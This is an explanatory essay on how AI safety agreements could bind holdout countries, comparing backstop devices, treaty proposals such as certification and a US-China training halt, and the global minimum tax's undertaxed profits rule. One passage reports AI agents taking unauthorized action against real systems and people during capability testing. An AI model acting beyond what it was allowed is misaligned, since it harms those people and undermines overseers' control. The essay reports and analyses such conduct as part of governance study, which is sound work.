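# Enforcing AI safety minimums on countries that do not join

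## Why holdouts matter and what a backstop rule does

A backstop is a rule that members of an international agreement apply to activity in or from another country because that country has not applied the agreement's requirement itself. Governments have written backstops into tax law, climate policy, fisheries rules and environmental treaties for much the same reason, which is that countries that don't accept a requirement gain an advantage over those that do. In AI, the requirement would be a safety minimum, something every developer of advanced AI should have to do regardless of its home country, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. A holdout is a country that has not adopted the minimum, or that has adopted it but does not enforce it, for example because it has a testing law but no inspectors.

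Holdouts matter a lot in AI because so few countries build the most advanced systems. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the most capable general-purpose models are developed mostly in the United States and China, while the risks are global. Other governments have to deal with models from companies they can neither license nor tax. If the United States or China stays outside an agreement on frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time), the agreement won't cover much of what it is meant to govern.

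### The free-rider problem

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, each have one large AI developer, and a safety test costs each country 10 units in fees, delay and lost business. Each test also lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt all three countries, a benefit worth 4 units to each of them. These numbers are invented, and any others would work if a test costs a country more than that country gains from it but less than all three gain together. If all three test, each pays 10 and gets 12, which leaves it 2 better off than if nobody tested. If only A and B test, all three countries get 8, but A and B each pay 10 while C pays nothing.

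C gets 8 by staying out and 2 by joining, so it stays out. Economists call this free riding, which means taking a benefit without helping to provide it. A and B are now each 2 worse off than before the agreement, and either could improve its position by dropping the test.

The example so far assumes that developers stay where they are. If A's developer can train in C instead, A loses both the business and the safety benefit. This movement of regulated activity to places where the rule does not apply is called leakage. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 essay published by United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Marwala argues that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move development elsewhere instead of stopping it, and that avoiding safety rules can then become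 a competitive edge. Marwala names no developer that has done so, and it is hard to know how large such leakage would be. Staff, data centres and power contracts do not move quickly, though a company can rent computing power abroad. The fear of leakage can weaken a rule even if nobody moves. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted that opponents of AI regulation were already citing national competitiveness, and thought that this pressure might grow as the technology advanced.

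A backstop must cost C more than 6 to make joining its better option, because C saves 10 by staying out and gives up the 4 that its own test would have brought it. Suppose the backstop costs C only 5, which A and B collect as a fee and split equally. A and B each come out at plus 0.5, so the agreement no longer leaves them worse off. C comes out at 3, which is still better than the 2 it would get by joining. This arrangement might last for years, with C's model untested throughout.

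### How AI harm crosses borders

An AI model can cause harm outside its developer's home country. The simplest route is the internet, which lets a company serve users in countries where it has no office. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but the material can appear wherever the model is available.

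An AI model can harm people in countries where it is not sold. Someone in one country can use a model from a second to attack computer systems in a third, or to work on a chemical weapon. Ho and colleagues conclude from such effects that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even inside the country that regulates. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, removes another point of control, since anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy and try to remove its safeguards.

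An AI system can cause harm without ever being sold. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A similar event could happen in a holdout whose developers sell nothing to members, and a rule that applies at the point of sale would not cover it.

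### Four devices

Members can collect a charge that the holdout failed to impose. Under the global minimum tax, for example, other countries may collect tax on a multinational's lightly taxed profits when the countries with a better claim have not. A secondary rule is a backstop that takes effect only when the country with the first right to act has not acted.

Members can also even out costs at the border. The European Union, for example, charges importers of goods such as steel for carbon emissions that the producer's country did not price.

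A harsher measure is to refuse entry, as the United States does with shrimp from fisheries that do not protect sea turtles from the nets. A market-access condition is any requirement that a foreign firm or country must meet before its goods or services can be sold. An import requirement is a market-access condition that concerns how a product is made, as the shrimp rule does.

Finally, members can withhold inputs. Ho and colleagues cite the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to block sales of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An export control is a legal limit on supplying a good, technology or service to certain countries or users. The controls on China apply whether or not Chinese developers test their models, so they are an example of withholding inputs but not a backstop for a safety minimum.

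The four differ in what they do about the underlying harm, so they can't be ranked simply by strength. When the harm is a missing payment, as in tax, collecting the payment repairs it. A fee on an untested AI model raises money but leaves the model untested. A border charge stops a holdout's producers from undercutting members' firms in the members' own market, but the holdout can still sell to the rest of the world as before. Refusing entry keeps a dangerous model away from lawful customers in member countries, but it does nothing about stolen models, published weights or an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

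Withholding inputs acts most directly on the source of the risk. A developer without enough compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model, cannot build the model at all, or builds it later. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would reach any given level about four years after them. The delay may be valuable, but it does not make the eventual model safer, and a developer short of chips has one more reason to skip a test that uses them.

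Each device can also work as a threat. If C adopts the test to escape a fee or regain its chip supply, C's own regulators remove the harm, so the members don't have to. This works only if the members drop the fee or resume supply once C complies, because a permanent embargo would give C no reason to comply.

### Five questions for every case

The existing cases come from very different fields, and a measure that worked on shipping companies might fail on AI developers for reasons largely unrelated to its drafting. Five questions make the comparison easier.

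1. What is the chokepoint? A chokepoint is something that the holdout needs and members control, such as a market, a port, a bank or a chip factory. It is only as good as the holdout's lack of alternatives. Often no single country controls it, and the members then have to hold together as well.

2. Can members observe compliance from outside? An inspector can board a ship in port. A finished AI model carries little evidence of how carefully its developer tested it, and Ho and colleagues expected that adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be highly difficult. Marwala's essay proposes "governance passports", auditable records of how developers train, test and monitor a model, as a condition of market access. Somebody would still have to check the records against what happened in the holdout's laboratories.

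3. Does enforcing pay the enforcer or cost it? A tax brings in revenue. Refusing entry deprives members' own customers of a product, and an export control deprives members' own firms of sales. In the example above, A and B would each gain 4 if C gave way, so each could sensibly spend up to that much on making C do so. If C does not give way, they have lost the money as well, and C knows this.

4. How powerful is the holdout? A small country may have no choice but to comply. A large one can retaliate, or bargain for a carve-out, an exemption from the backstop for a particular country or group of firms. For frontier AI the likely holdouts include the two largest economies in the world.

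5. Does the backstop remove the harm, or only the competitive advantage of causing it? The fee of 5 units in the example removed most of C's advantage and none of the danger. For some purposes that is enough, because it keeps the members' agreement from collapsing. For an accident that could hurt everybody it is not.

### International AI commitments in late 2026

The most detailed recent commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later,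 adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits one company, Sakana AI. Canada's page describes the statement as open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra governments.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Two of the leading American developers have therefore made promises that their own government has not. The French and Canadian signatories, Mistral AI and Cohere, fall below the training-compute threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier.

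The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive results, and channels for reporting serious incidents. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a good deal of discretion, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) name verification among the areas that need immediate results, but Canada's copy omits the word from the same sentence. The declaration has no clause on countries or developers that stay out.

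On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. A common baseline would be close to a safety minimum. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica (2026) noted, so a successor will have to get it negotiated. The Barbados summit where he made the first appeal also produced a proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. Such benefits might persuade some holdouts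 to join without any backstop, which Ho and colleagues raise as one of their more speculative ideas.

Meanwhile, Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the need for joint guardrails to manage AI safety, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. The leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how that would work.

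In December, EU ministers proposed a global agreement on controlling AI development, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Хартия'97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), and China said it backs a global safety framework, according to Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026). There is more than one agreement a country could join, so whether it is a holdout depends on which agreement is meant. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

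Governments have done much less in binding law than in diplomacy. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are legally binding. None of these jurisdictions except the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed a different sample of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some draft AI treaties already include clauses for non-members, but most governments would first have to require their own developers to meet the test they want a holdout to adopt.

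## Proposals for covering holdouts in an AI safety agreement

An AI agreement could cover holdouts by grading countries, as aviation authorities do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would inspect national regulators and certify the countries that met a minimum standard. Members would bar imports of AI-dependent goods from uncertified countries and stop exporting AI chips to them. Other researchers have since drafted agreements that start with a pact between the United States and China, or with a coalition that includes neither.

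### Certifying countries instead of companies

To earn a certificate, a country would have to adopt the organization's standards in law and show that it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues take the enforcement requirement from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that grades countries on both their laws against money laundering and eleven practical outcomes.

In one proposed version, each country would license the training of large models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The suggested cut-off for a large model is 10^24 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, which are the usual measure of the compute used in training. Data centres would be barred from serving unlicensed firms, which would make the licence hard to avoid.

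Certifying countries also keeps foreign inspectors away from company secrets, because only the domestic regulator deals with the developers. Countries too small to run a capable regulator could ask the organization to monitor their firms directly. But a developer in a country that has not joined would lose its foreign customers however well it tested its models, and could do little except lobby its government to join.

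The import rule is broad. Members would admit a relevant AI product only if every country in its supply chain had a certificate. Read literally, that could cover a drug or accounting software designed with the help of an uncertified model, and customs officers could not tell by inspecting the product. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to timber, where certifiers follow wood from forest to shop because legal and illegal planks look the same. They note that digital files can also carry marks of origin, but concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower rule covering only AI models and services sold as such would be much easier to police, but it would let in more products made with uncertified AI.

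On the export side, members would withhold chips, models and other AI inputs from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues would copy the "no undercut" policy of existing export-control groups, under which members don't make a sale that another member has refused. They expect a certificate to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since governments already restrict chip sales for other reasons. This considerably weakens the incentive for China, the country that matters most, because it could adopt the whole minimum, pass its inspection and still not get the chips.

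### Making enforcement the default

Enforcement has its own free-rider problem, because trade bans cost the countries that impose them. Suppose countries A and B have certificates and C does not. Under an ordinary agreement, A's government has to decide to ban C's models, which annoys customers at home, and then hope that B does the same. B is in the same position, so quite possibly neither acts.

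Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification, after some lead time. A would have to write them into its law to get its certificate, and they would then apply to any country without one. If A later repealed them to spare its customers, it would lose its certificate and B's law would shut out its products. To exempt C, A would have to persuade the other members to change the rules. Enforcement usually requires members to act together, but here they would need to act together to avoid enforcing.

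How well this holds depends on how much of the market certified countries account for. Suppose, using invented figures, that trade in AI products is worth 100 in total and certified countries account for 70. A member that leaves exchanges free trade with a market of 70 for free trade with one of 30, so it is worse off. But if a country that accounts for 30 leaves for its own reasons, certified countries then account for 40 and uncertified ones for 60. On trade grounds alone, each remaining member would then do better to leave too.

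Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade and think the departure of a few key markets might be enough to start it. If a key state left, they think the agreement might shrink to a weaker form that only asks members to adopt the bans, "if it survived at all". They also expect the strong form to need more political will at the outset. The same incentives help an agreement that has passed the halfway point, because outsiders then have more to gain by joining.

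These proposals are modeled on the country ratings used in aviation, shipping and finance. In aviation, for example, the US regulator can bar a country's airlines when the country's safety oversight falls below the international standard. The proposals also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their goals. That finding is encouraging but not conclusive, because many of those treaties are about trade to begin with, and a safety treaty with a trade ban attached might not do as well.

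In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and compared Trager and colleagues' plan to the EU AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems off the EU market. The Act applies to individual systems, so a careful developer from a holdout country can still sell in the EU. Scholefield and colleagues thought certification could be a powerful incentive if leading countries such as the United States and China adopted it. If those two are the holdouts, it is much less clear which side would be isolated. Trager and colleagues observe that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. Their plan also covers only civilian AI, so a holdout's military could keep training any system it wanted.

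### A halt led by the United States and China

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, think that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) would probably kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would therefore make the minimum a ban on training stronger general-purpose models until researchers know how to make them safe, which could take decades.

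The draft has two thresholds. Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 operations without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft bans runs above 10^24. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban training at the scale where Trager and colleagues would start to require a licence. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about three times the 10^24 limit. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed disagree on where regulation should start, with their lowest thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25.

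To enforce the limits, members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared sites under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a group with a small hidden cluster could break the rules, but not quickly.

Under the proposed agreement, only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales to non-members would face a "presumption of denial". Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly, even among members, because they worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could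 cut off this access too, and block non-members from using AI models over the internet.

The draft's articles on chips and training do not ban importing AI from outside the coalition. MIRI proposed such a ban in a later post about non-members, mainly to stop developers who skimp on safety from undercutting firms in member countries. The post also proposes benefits for joining, such as use of the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs for poorer countries.

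If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues base these actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive action. They would require credible evidence, proportionate force, a public statement of the conditions for stopping, and an end to operations once the threat has gone. MIRI's *Summary* presents the draft as a way to avert military conflict by giving countries alternatives and stating in advance what would provoke an attack.

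A single member could carry out such an attack, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. The Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, decides only by consensus, so either country could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Other members would have promised not to retaliate, but the country under attack would have made no such promise.

### What partial adoption costs

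Holdouts would burden the coalition even if none of them came close to superintelligence. MIRI's post on non-members begins with the work of monitoring them. This work is greatest at the start, when there are many countries to watch and few to share the task, and it is hardest for small members with limited intelligence services. A member that wanted to cheat could also hide its research in a holdout country.

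Researchers can also move to holdouts, and so few can advance the most capable models that even a handful moving could make a large difference to a holdout's programme. Companies in prospective member countries would see rivals abroad avoiding the agreement's costs, and would lobby their own governments not to join. MIRI thinks this reluctance could spread from country to country. It does not measure any of these effects, but its argument about lobbying at least fits how competing companies usually behave.

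Algorithmic research poses the most serious problem because it keeps lowering the compute a model needs. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a little over four years of such progress would reduce the compute for a model that now takes 10^24 operations to 10^22, a level nobody monitors. The draft bans this research in member countries, but a holdout's scientists could continue it and publish their results. MIRI answers that a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

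Unlike trade measures, the draft's research ban also covers what members' citizens and companies do abroad. They could not fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a holdout to continue such work would risk arrest on coming home. This would probably deter people with families and property in member countries more than it would deter a holdout's own graduates.

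Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how long a halt would hold back developers in countries that did not take part. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years, which is a useful delay but well short of decades.

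The argument is stronger for the supply of chips, which is the chokepoint. According to MIRI, American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only source of the machines that print the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the memory market. MIRI concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for outsiders to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. China is trying to develop its own capacity at each of these steps, so a coalition without it would face a determined competitor.

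MIRI's main precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, with North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat a country that breaks the norm. North Korea is an awkward example because it has nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions from most of the world. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them without ever signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They still credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, which may be a fair result for nuclear weapons. But they also hold that one superintelligence anywhere would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, a regime with four failures has not worked, which is presumably why they want the agreement to provide for military action.

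Critics have mostly objected to the draft's politics. One asked publicly why a superpower would hand over power that it could never take back, and recalled that the Soviet Union would not even accept an American offer to place America's own atomic weapons under the United Nations. The withdrawal terms illustrate this worry, since they require a country to give a year's notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves. The drafters replied that they were imagining a world in which leaders already feared superintelligence and a country could either join and have chips or stay out and have none. They also admitted that they had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms.

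The reply is reasonable, but it means that countries must be persuaded mostly by fear before the backstop can have any effect. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist yet, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring that a worldwide moratorium needs, and suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it.

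### Starting without the superpowers

A third proposal assumes that Washington and Beijing will both refuse at first. It is meant for middle powers, countries that cannot compete seriously in a race to superintelligence or stop one on their own. They would form a coalition and press all other countries, including the superpowers, to accept a system of verified limits such as the one in MIRI's draft. Otherwise, it argues, middle powers will have to ally themselves with a superpower and hope that the winner respects their sovereignty.

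The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Governments could sign before then without provoking anyone, and each could see how many others were willing. The drafters chose figures they thought high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one.

From then on, members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. Members would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research and the further penalties for crossing each one, ranging from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would act at the same time, partly so that a superpower could not direct its retaliation at whichever one moved first. In extreme cases, members would treat the research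 as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The drafters hope that pressure will eventually make the superpowers' rivalry a reason to join. As the coalition grows, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone. This is the cascade that Trager and colleagues feared, but here it would favour the members.

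The drafters admit that even full economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, because it may then accept very large temporary losses for a chance of total victory. A critic suggested that American or Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would absorb enormous losses to get there. The drafters agreed that this was reasonable and pointed to the right of self-defence. They added that sanctions could still slow a superpower's programme and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously. Military deterrence would be a heavy demand on these countries, which came together because they were too weak to compete.

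The same critic raised a second problem that may well arise sooner: the United States can pressure members one at a time and offer each a reason to defect. The drafting side conceded the point and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. It also thought the coalition would need governments that truly believed in the danger, because those with weaker motives would defect easily.

Brookings, the American think tank, wrote in September 2026 that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually narrow the choices of Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers in industry, defence and science. Restrictions on imported AI services would therefore hurt the coalition's own companies from the first day. If the agreement entered into force at its minimum size, up to 80 percent of the world economy would still be outside it. By the calculation in the certification example, each member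 would then be giving up more trade than it protected.

### Who has to join first

The three designs differ most in whose signature they need at the start.

| | Certification | US-China halt | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | A separate group, building on MIRI's draft |
| Who joins first | A group of aligned states, perhaps a small one | The United States and China | Countries with 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of population |
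| Chokepoint | Access to members' markets, then chips | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Members' markets and exports |
| Main precedents | Aviation, shipping and finance ratings | Nuclear and other arms-control treaties | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties |
| Final step against a holdout | Exclusion from trade in AI | Military action | Military action in self-defence |

Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed the other proposals before outlining their own treaty, think an agreement can work only if the United States and China join. That seems right for an agreement that has to stop every dangerous project. But a treaty that requires particular countries to join lets any one of them block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force.

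Using a percentage as the threshold for entry into force avoids the veto. The Paris Agreement on climate change required 55 countries with 55 percent of global emissions, and it took effect within a year of its adoption. The emissions requirement ensured that its members were responsible for much of the problem. The middle-power test does not ensure this for AI, because it is based on economic output and population, which are poor guides to which countries train frontier models or make chips.

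The GDP and population thresholds also produce some odd results. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea together account for more than 20 percent of world GDP but only about a tenth of the population, so they would need India or several large developing countries to join before the agreement took effect. Yet a different group could meet both thresholds without the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan, and would then have little to withhold from a superpower except its purchases. If the members' power comes from the chip supply chain, the entry rule should probably depend on the countries that control it. This would bring back some of the veto problem, and Washington and Beijing would press those countries hardest.

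### Borrowing from carbon markets

Some newer ideas come from economic regulation instead of arms control. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026) proposes tradable permits for compute. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits up to that amount. Developers could trade these permits, as factories and power stations trade emissions permits under the EU's emissions trading system. Christoph credits that system with cutting the emissions it covers by roughly 47 percent, despite a poor start.

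The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on its safeguards. As an illustration, an independent evaluator might assign a multiplier of 0.8 to a developer with strong safeguards and 1.5 to one with weak safeguards. For a training run that uses 100 units of compute, the first developer would need 80 permits and the second 150. Safety work would then save developers money, whereas a simple pass-or-fail test gives them no reason to do more than pass.

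Christoph acknowledges that regulators would have to decide which runs count as high-stakes, stop developers from splitting a large run into small ones, and keep the monitoring from turning into government surveillance. Another difficulty is that compute, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, is not harmful in itself.

The article borrows the cap from climate policy but not the border charge, so it has no way to restrain developers in holdouts. They would need no permits and could train as much as they liked, while the cap made compute scarce and expensive for members' developers, which is a clear case of leakage. Christoph would let countries recognise one another's audits and would spend auction revenue on testing capacity in poorer countries. Those measures give poor countries reasons to join, but they would do little to persuade a country that already has its own frontier developers.

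Members could put a charge on AI services from non-member countries, in proportion to the permits the developer would have needed in a member country. To calculate the charge, they would have to know how much compute the developer had used and how good its safeguards were. Cloud companies in member countries keep records of compute use, but operators of data centres in holdout countries need not share theirs, and only an evaluator with access to the model could judge the safeguards.

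A rule modeled closely on the global minimum tax would go further than these proposals. If a holdout's regulator skipped the safety test, a member's regulator would carry it out, just as another country can collect a tax that the home country left uncollected. None of the proposals includes such a rule. Trager and colleagues come closest, since their bans depend on whether the home regulator does its job, but if it doesn't, members refuse to buy the model and it remains untested.

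## The undertaxed profits rule in the global minimum tax

The global minimum tax is probably the most complete secondary rule that governments have built. Large multinational groups should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. When one country charges less, another may collect the difference. In *GLoBE*, Dagan describes the underlying deal as a cartel-like agreement with a defense against defectors. In October 2021, 136 of 140 members accepted the deal in a negotiating forum run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries.

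The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains that no member had to introduce the tax, but any member that did had to follow the common rules. Every member, including the United States, accepted that the others could apply those rules.

### How the three taxes fit together

The rules apply to groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more in at least two of the previous four years. For each country, a group adds up its profits and the taxes it paid on them. If the tax comes to less than 15 percent, three taxes can make up the shortfall, in a fixed order:

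1. The country where the group earned the profit can charge a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can charge the parent, under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither country acts, other countries where the group operates can collect the money from its subsidiaries there, under the undertaxed profits rule.

The income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule are both secondary rules.

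Suppose a group has its parent in country P and a subsidiary in country L. The subsidiary earns €100 million and pays 5 percent tax on it, which is 10 points below the minimum. OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021), the model law that countries copy into their own, excludes some profit as a return on real activity. The exclusion is 5 percent of payroll plus 5 percent of the value of tangible assets such as buildings and machines. With a payroll of €80 million and assets of €120 million, it comes to €4 million plus €6 million. The top-up is 10 percent of what remains:

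(15% − 5%) × (€100 million − €10 million) = €9 million

The group then pays €14 million of tax in total on the subsidiary's profit, so a group with many staff and factories in a low-tax country can end up with a tax rate slightly below 15 percent there.

If P has adopted the income inclusion rule, the parent pays P the €9 million. If P has not, a country where the group has a holding company lower in the ownership chain may charge that company instead. If no such country does, the undertaxed profits rule applies.

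Each adopting country's share of the €9 million is the average of its share of the group's employees and its share of the group's tangible assets. The calculation includes only countries where the rule is in force. Suppose A and B have adopted the rule but C, which has half of the group's remaining employees and assets, has not.

| Country | Employees | Tangible assets | Receives if C stays out | Receives if C adopts |
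|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | €200 million | €6 million | €3 million |
| B | 1,000 | €200 million | €3 million | €1.5 million |
| C | 6,000 | €400 million | Nothing | €4.5 million |

With C outside, A has five sixths of the employees that count and half of the assets, an average of two thirds. The group owes €9 million whether or not C joins. By staying out, C gives €4.5 million to A and B and saves the group nothing.

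A collects its €6 million from the group's subsidiary in A, normally by refusing to let it deduct some of its costs. If A's corporate tax rate is 25 percent, refusing €24 million of deductions raises the tax bill by €6 million. If the subsidiary has too few deductions that year, A carries the uncollected amount forward. Until A has collected it, A normally has no share in later years' top-ups for that group. This stops a country from claiming a share and then not collecting it.

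L can prevent all of this by charging the €9 million itself. Each euro it collects through its domestic top-up tax reduces the amount other countries may collect by one euro. The OECD's *Pillar Two model rules in a nutshell* presents this as preserving each country's primary right to tax its own income.

The chokepoint is the group's own business in adopting countries. A and B can act only because the group has subsidiaries there, and its sales to their residents from abroad make no difference. A rule of this kind could not reach an AI developer that served customers in A over the internet but had no office or data centre there.

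### The argument that no country can escape

In the safety-test example, country C saved 10 units by staying out. Here the group owes the tax whatever L, P or C decides, and their decisions affect only which government receives it. Mason (2022), in *A Wrench in GLOBE’s Diabolical Machinery*, calls such rules fiscal fail-safes, meaning that if one country does not tax, another automatically does. A government that keeps its rate low loses revenue without protecting any company from the tax, so it may as well collect the tax itself.

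According to Mason, a handful of high-tax countries could cover much of the world's corporate profit with the income inclusion rule even if no other country adopted it, because they host the parents of the most successful multinationals. But the rule was not enough, because parent companies might move to a country without it, and the adopters would then come under pressure to drop it. The undertaxed profits rule removes the tax benefit of moving, since the group would still owe the tax wherever else it had staff and assets.

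The rules would work only if enough countries adopted them to make it impractical for companies to arrange their business around them, and nobody knew exactly how many that was. Mason thought the system could start without the United States, where Congress had so far been unwilling to enact the tax. Other countries would then collect the tax from American corporate groups, and American lawmakers would face pressure to claim the money for their own treasury.

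Mason's immediate worry was the European Union, where a tax directive needs every member state's consent. This gave each of 27 countries a veto, even though the negotiators had worked hard to make a single defector harmless. Poland and then Hungary held up the directive while demanding EU funds that the European Commission had withheld over rule-of-law violations. The EU adopted the directive in December 2022. An AI agreement with a strong backstop could stall in the same way if members must agree unanimously to activate it.

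Much of this logic depends on each government wanting to collect the money. If L's regulator skips an AI safety test and A's regulator carries it out, L loses no revenue and saves the cost of testing. L might dislike having foreign inspectors examine its leading developer's model, and that could be reason enough to do the test itself. Checking is also easier in tax, because multinationals have to produce consolidated accounts anyway, which give tax authorities a starting point.

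### Why the incentives may be weaker

Cui (2024), in *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax*, also assumes that governments follow their country's financial interest, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is over what happens to P. Before any top-up, the €9 million belongs to a company from P and is part of P's national income. The money stays in P if P taxes the company, but leaves if L does.

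Suppose P adopts the income inclusion rule. L responds with a domestic top-up tax, since the group will have to pay €9 million anyway. P's treasury then receives no top-up, and P as a whole is €9 million poorer for having adopted the rule. Cui concludes that a government in P's position should not adopt it, and that L's tax makes sense only while such governments have the rule in place. If P repealed its rule, it would lose no top-up revenue, L would have less reason to keep its own tax, and the whole arrangement could collapse.

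Cui cites estimates by the economists Clemens Fuest and Florian Neumeier that the income inclusion rule could bring Germany between €5.1 billion and €6.7 billion a year from its companies' existing low-taxed foreign profits. If all the low-tax countries introduced domestic top-up taxes, they would collect that money instead. Germany would still gain €1.7 billion to €1.9 billion, because its companies would have less reason to shift profits abroad.

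Cui thinks the undertaxed profits rule does not solve this problem for P. A and B may take the €9 million, which hurts P. But if P adopts the income inclusion rule to collect the money itself, L will tax the profits first and P will still lose the money. Cui finds one exception, for profits the group earns in P. If these are lightly taxed, P does better to top up the tax itself than to let A and B do so.

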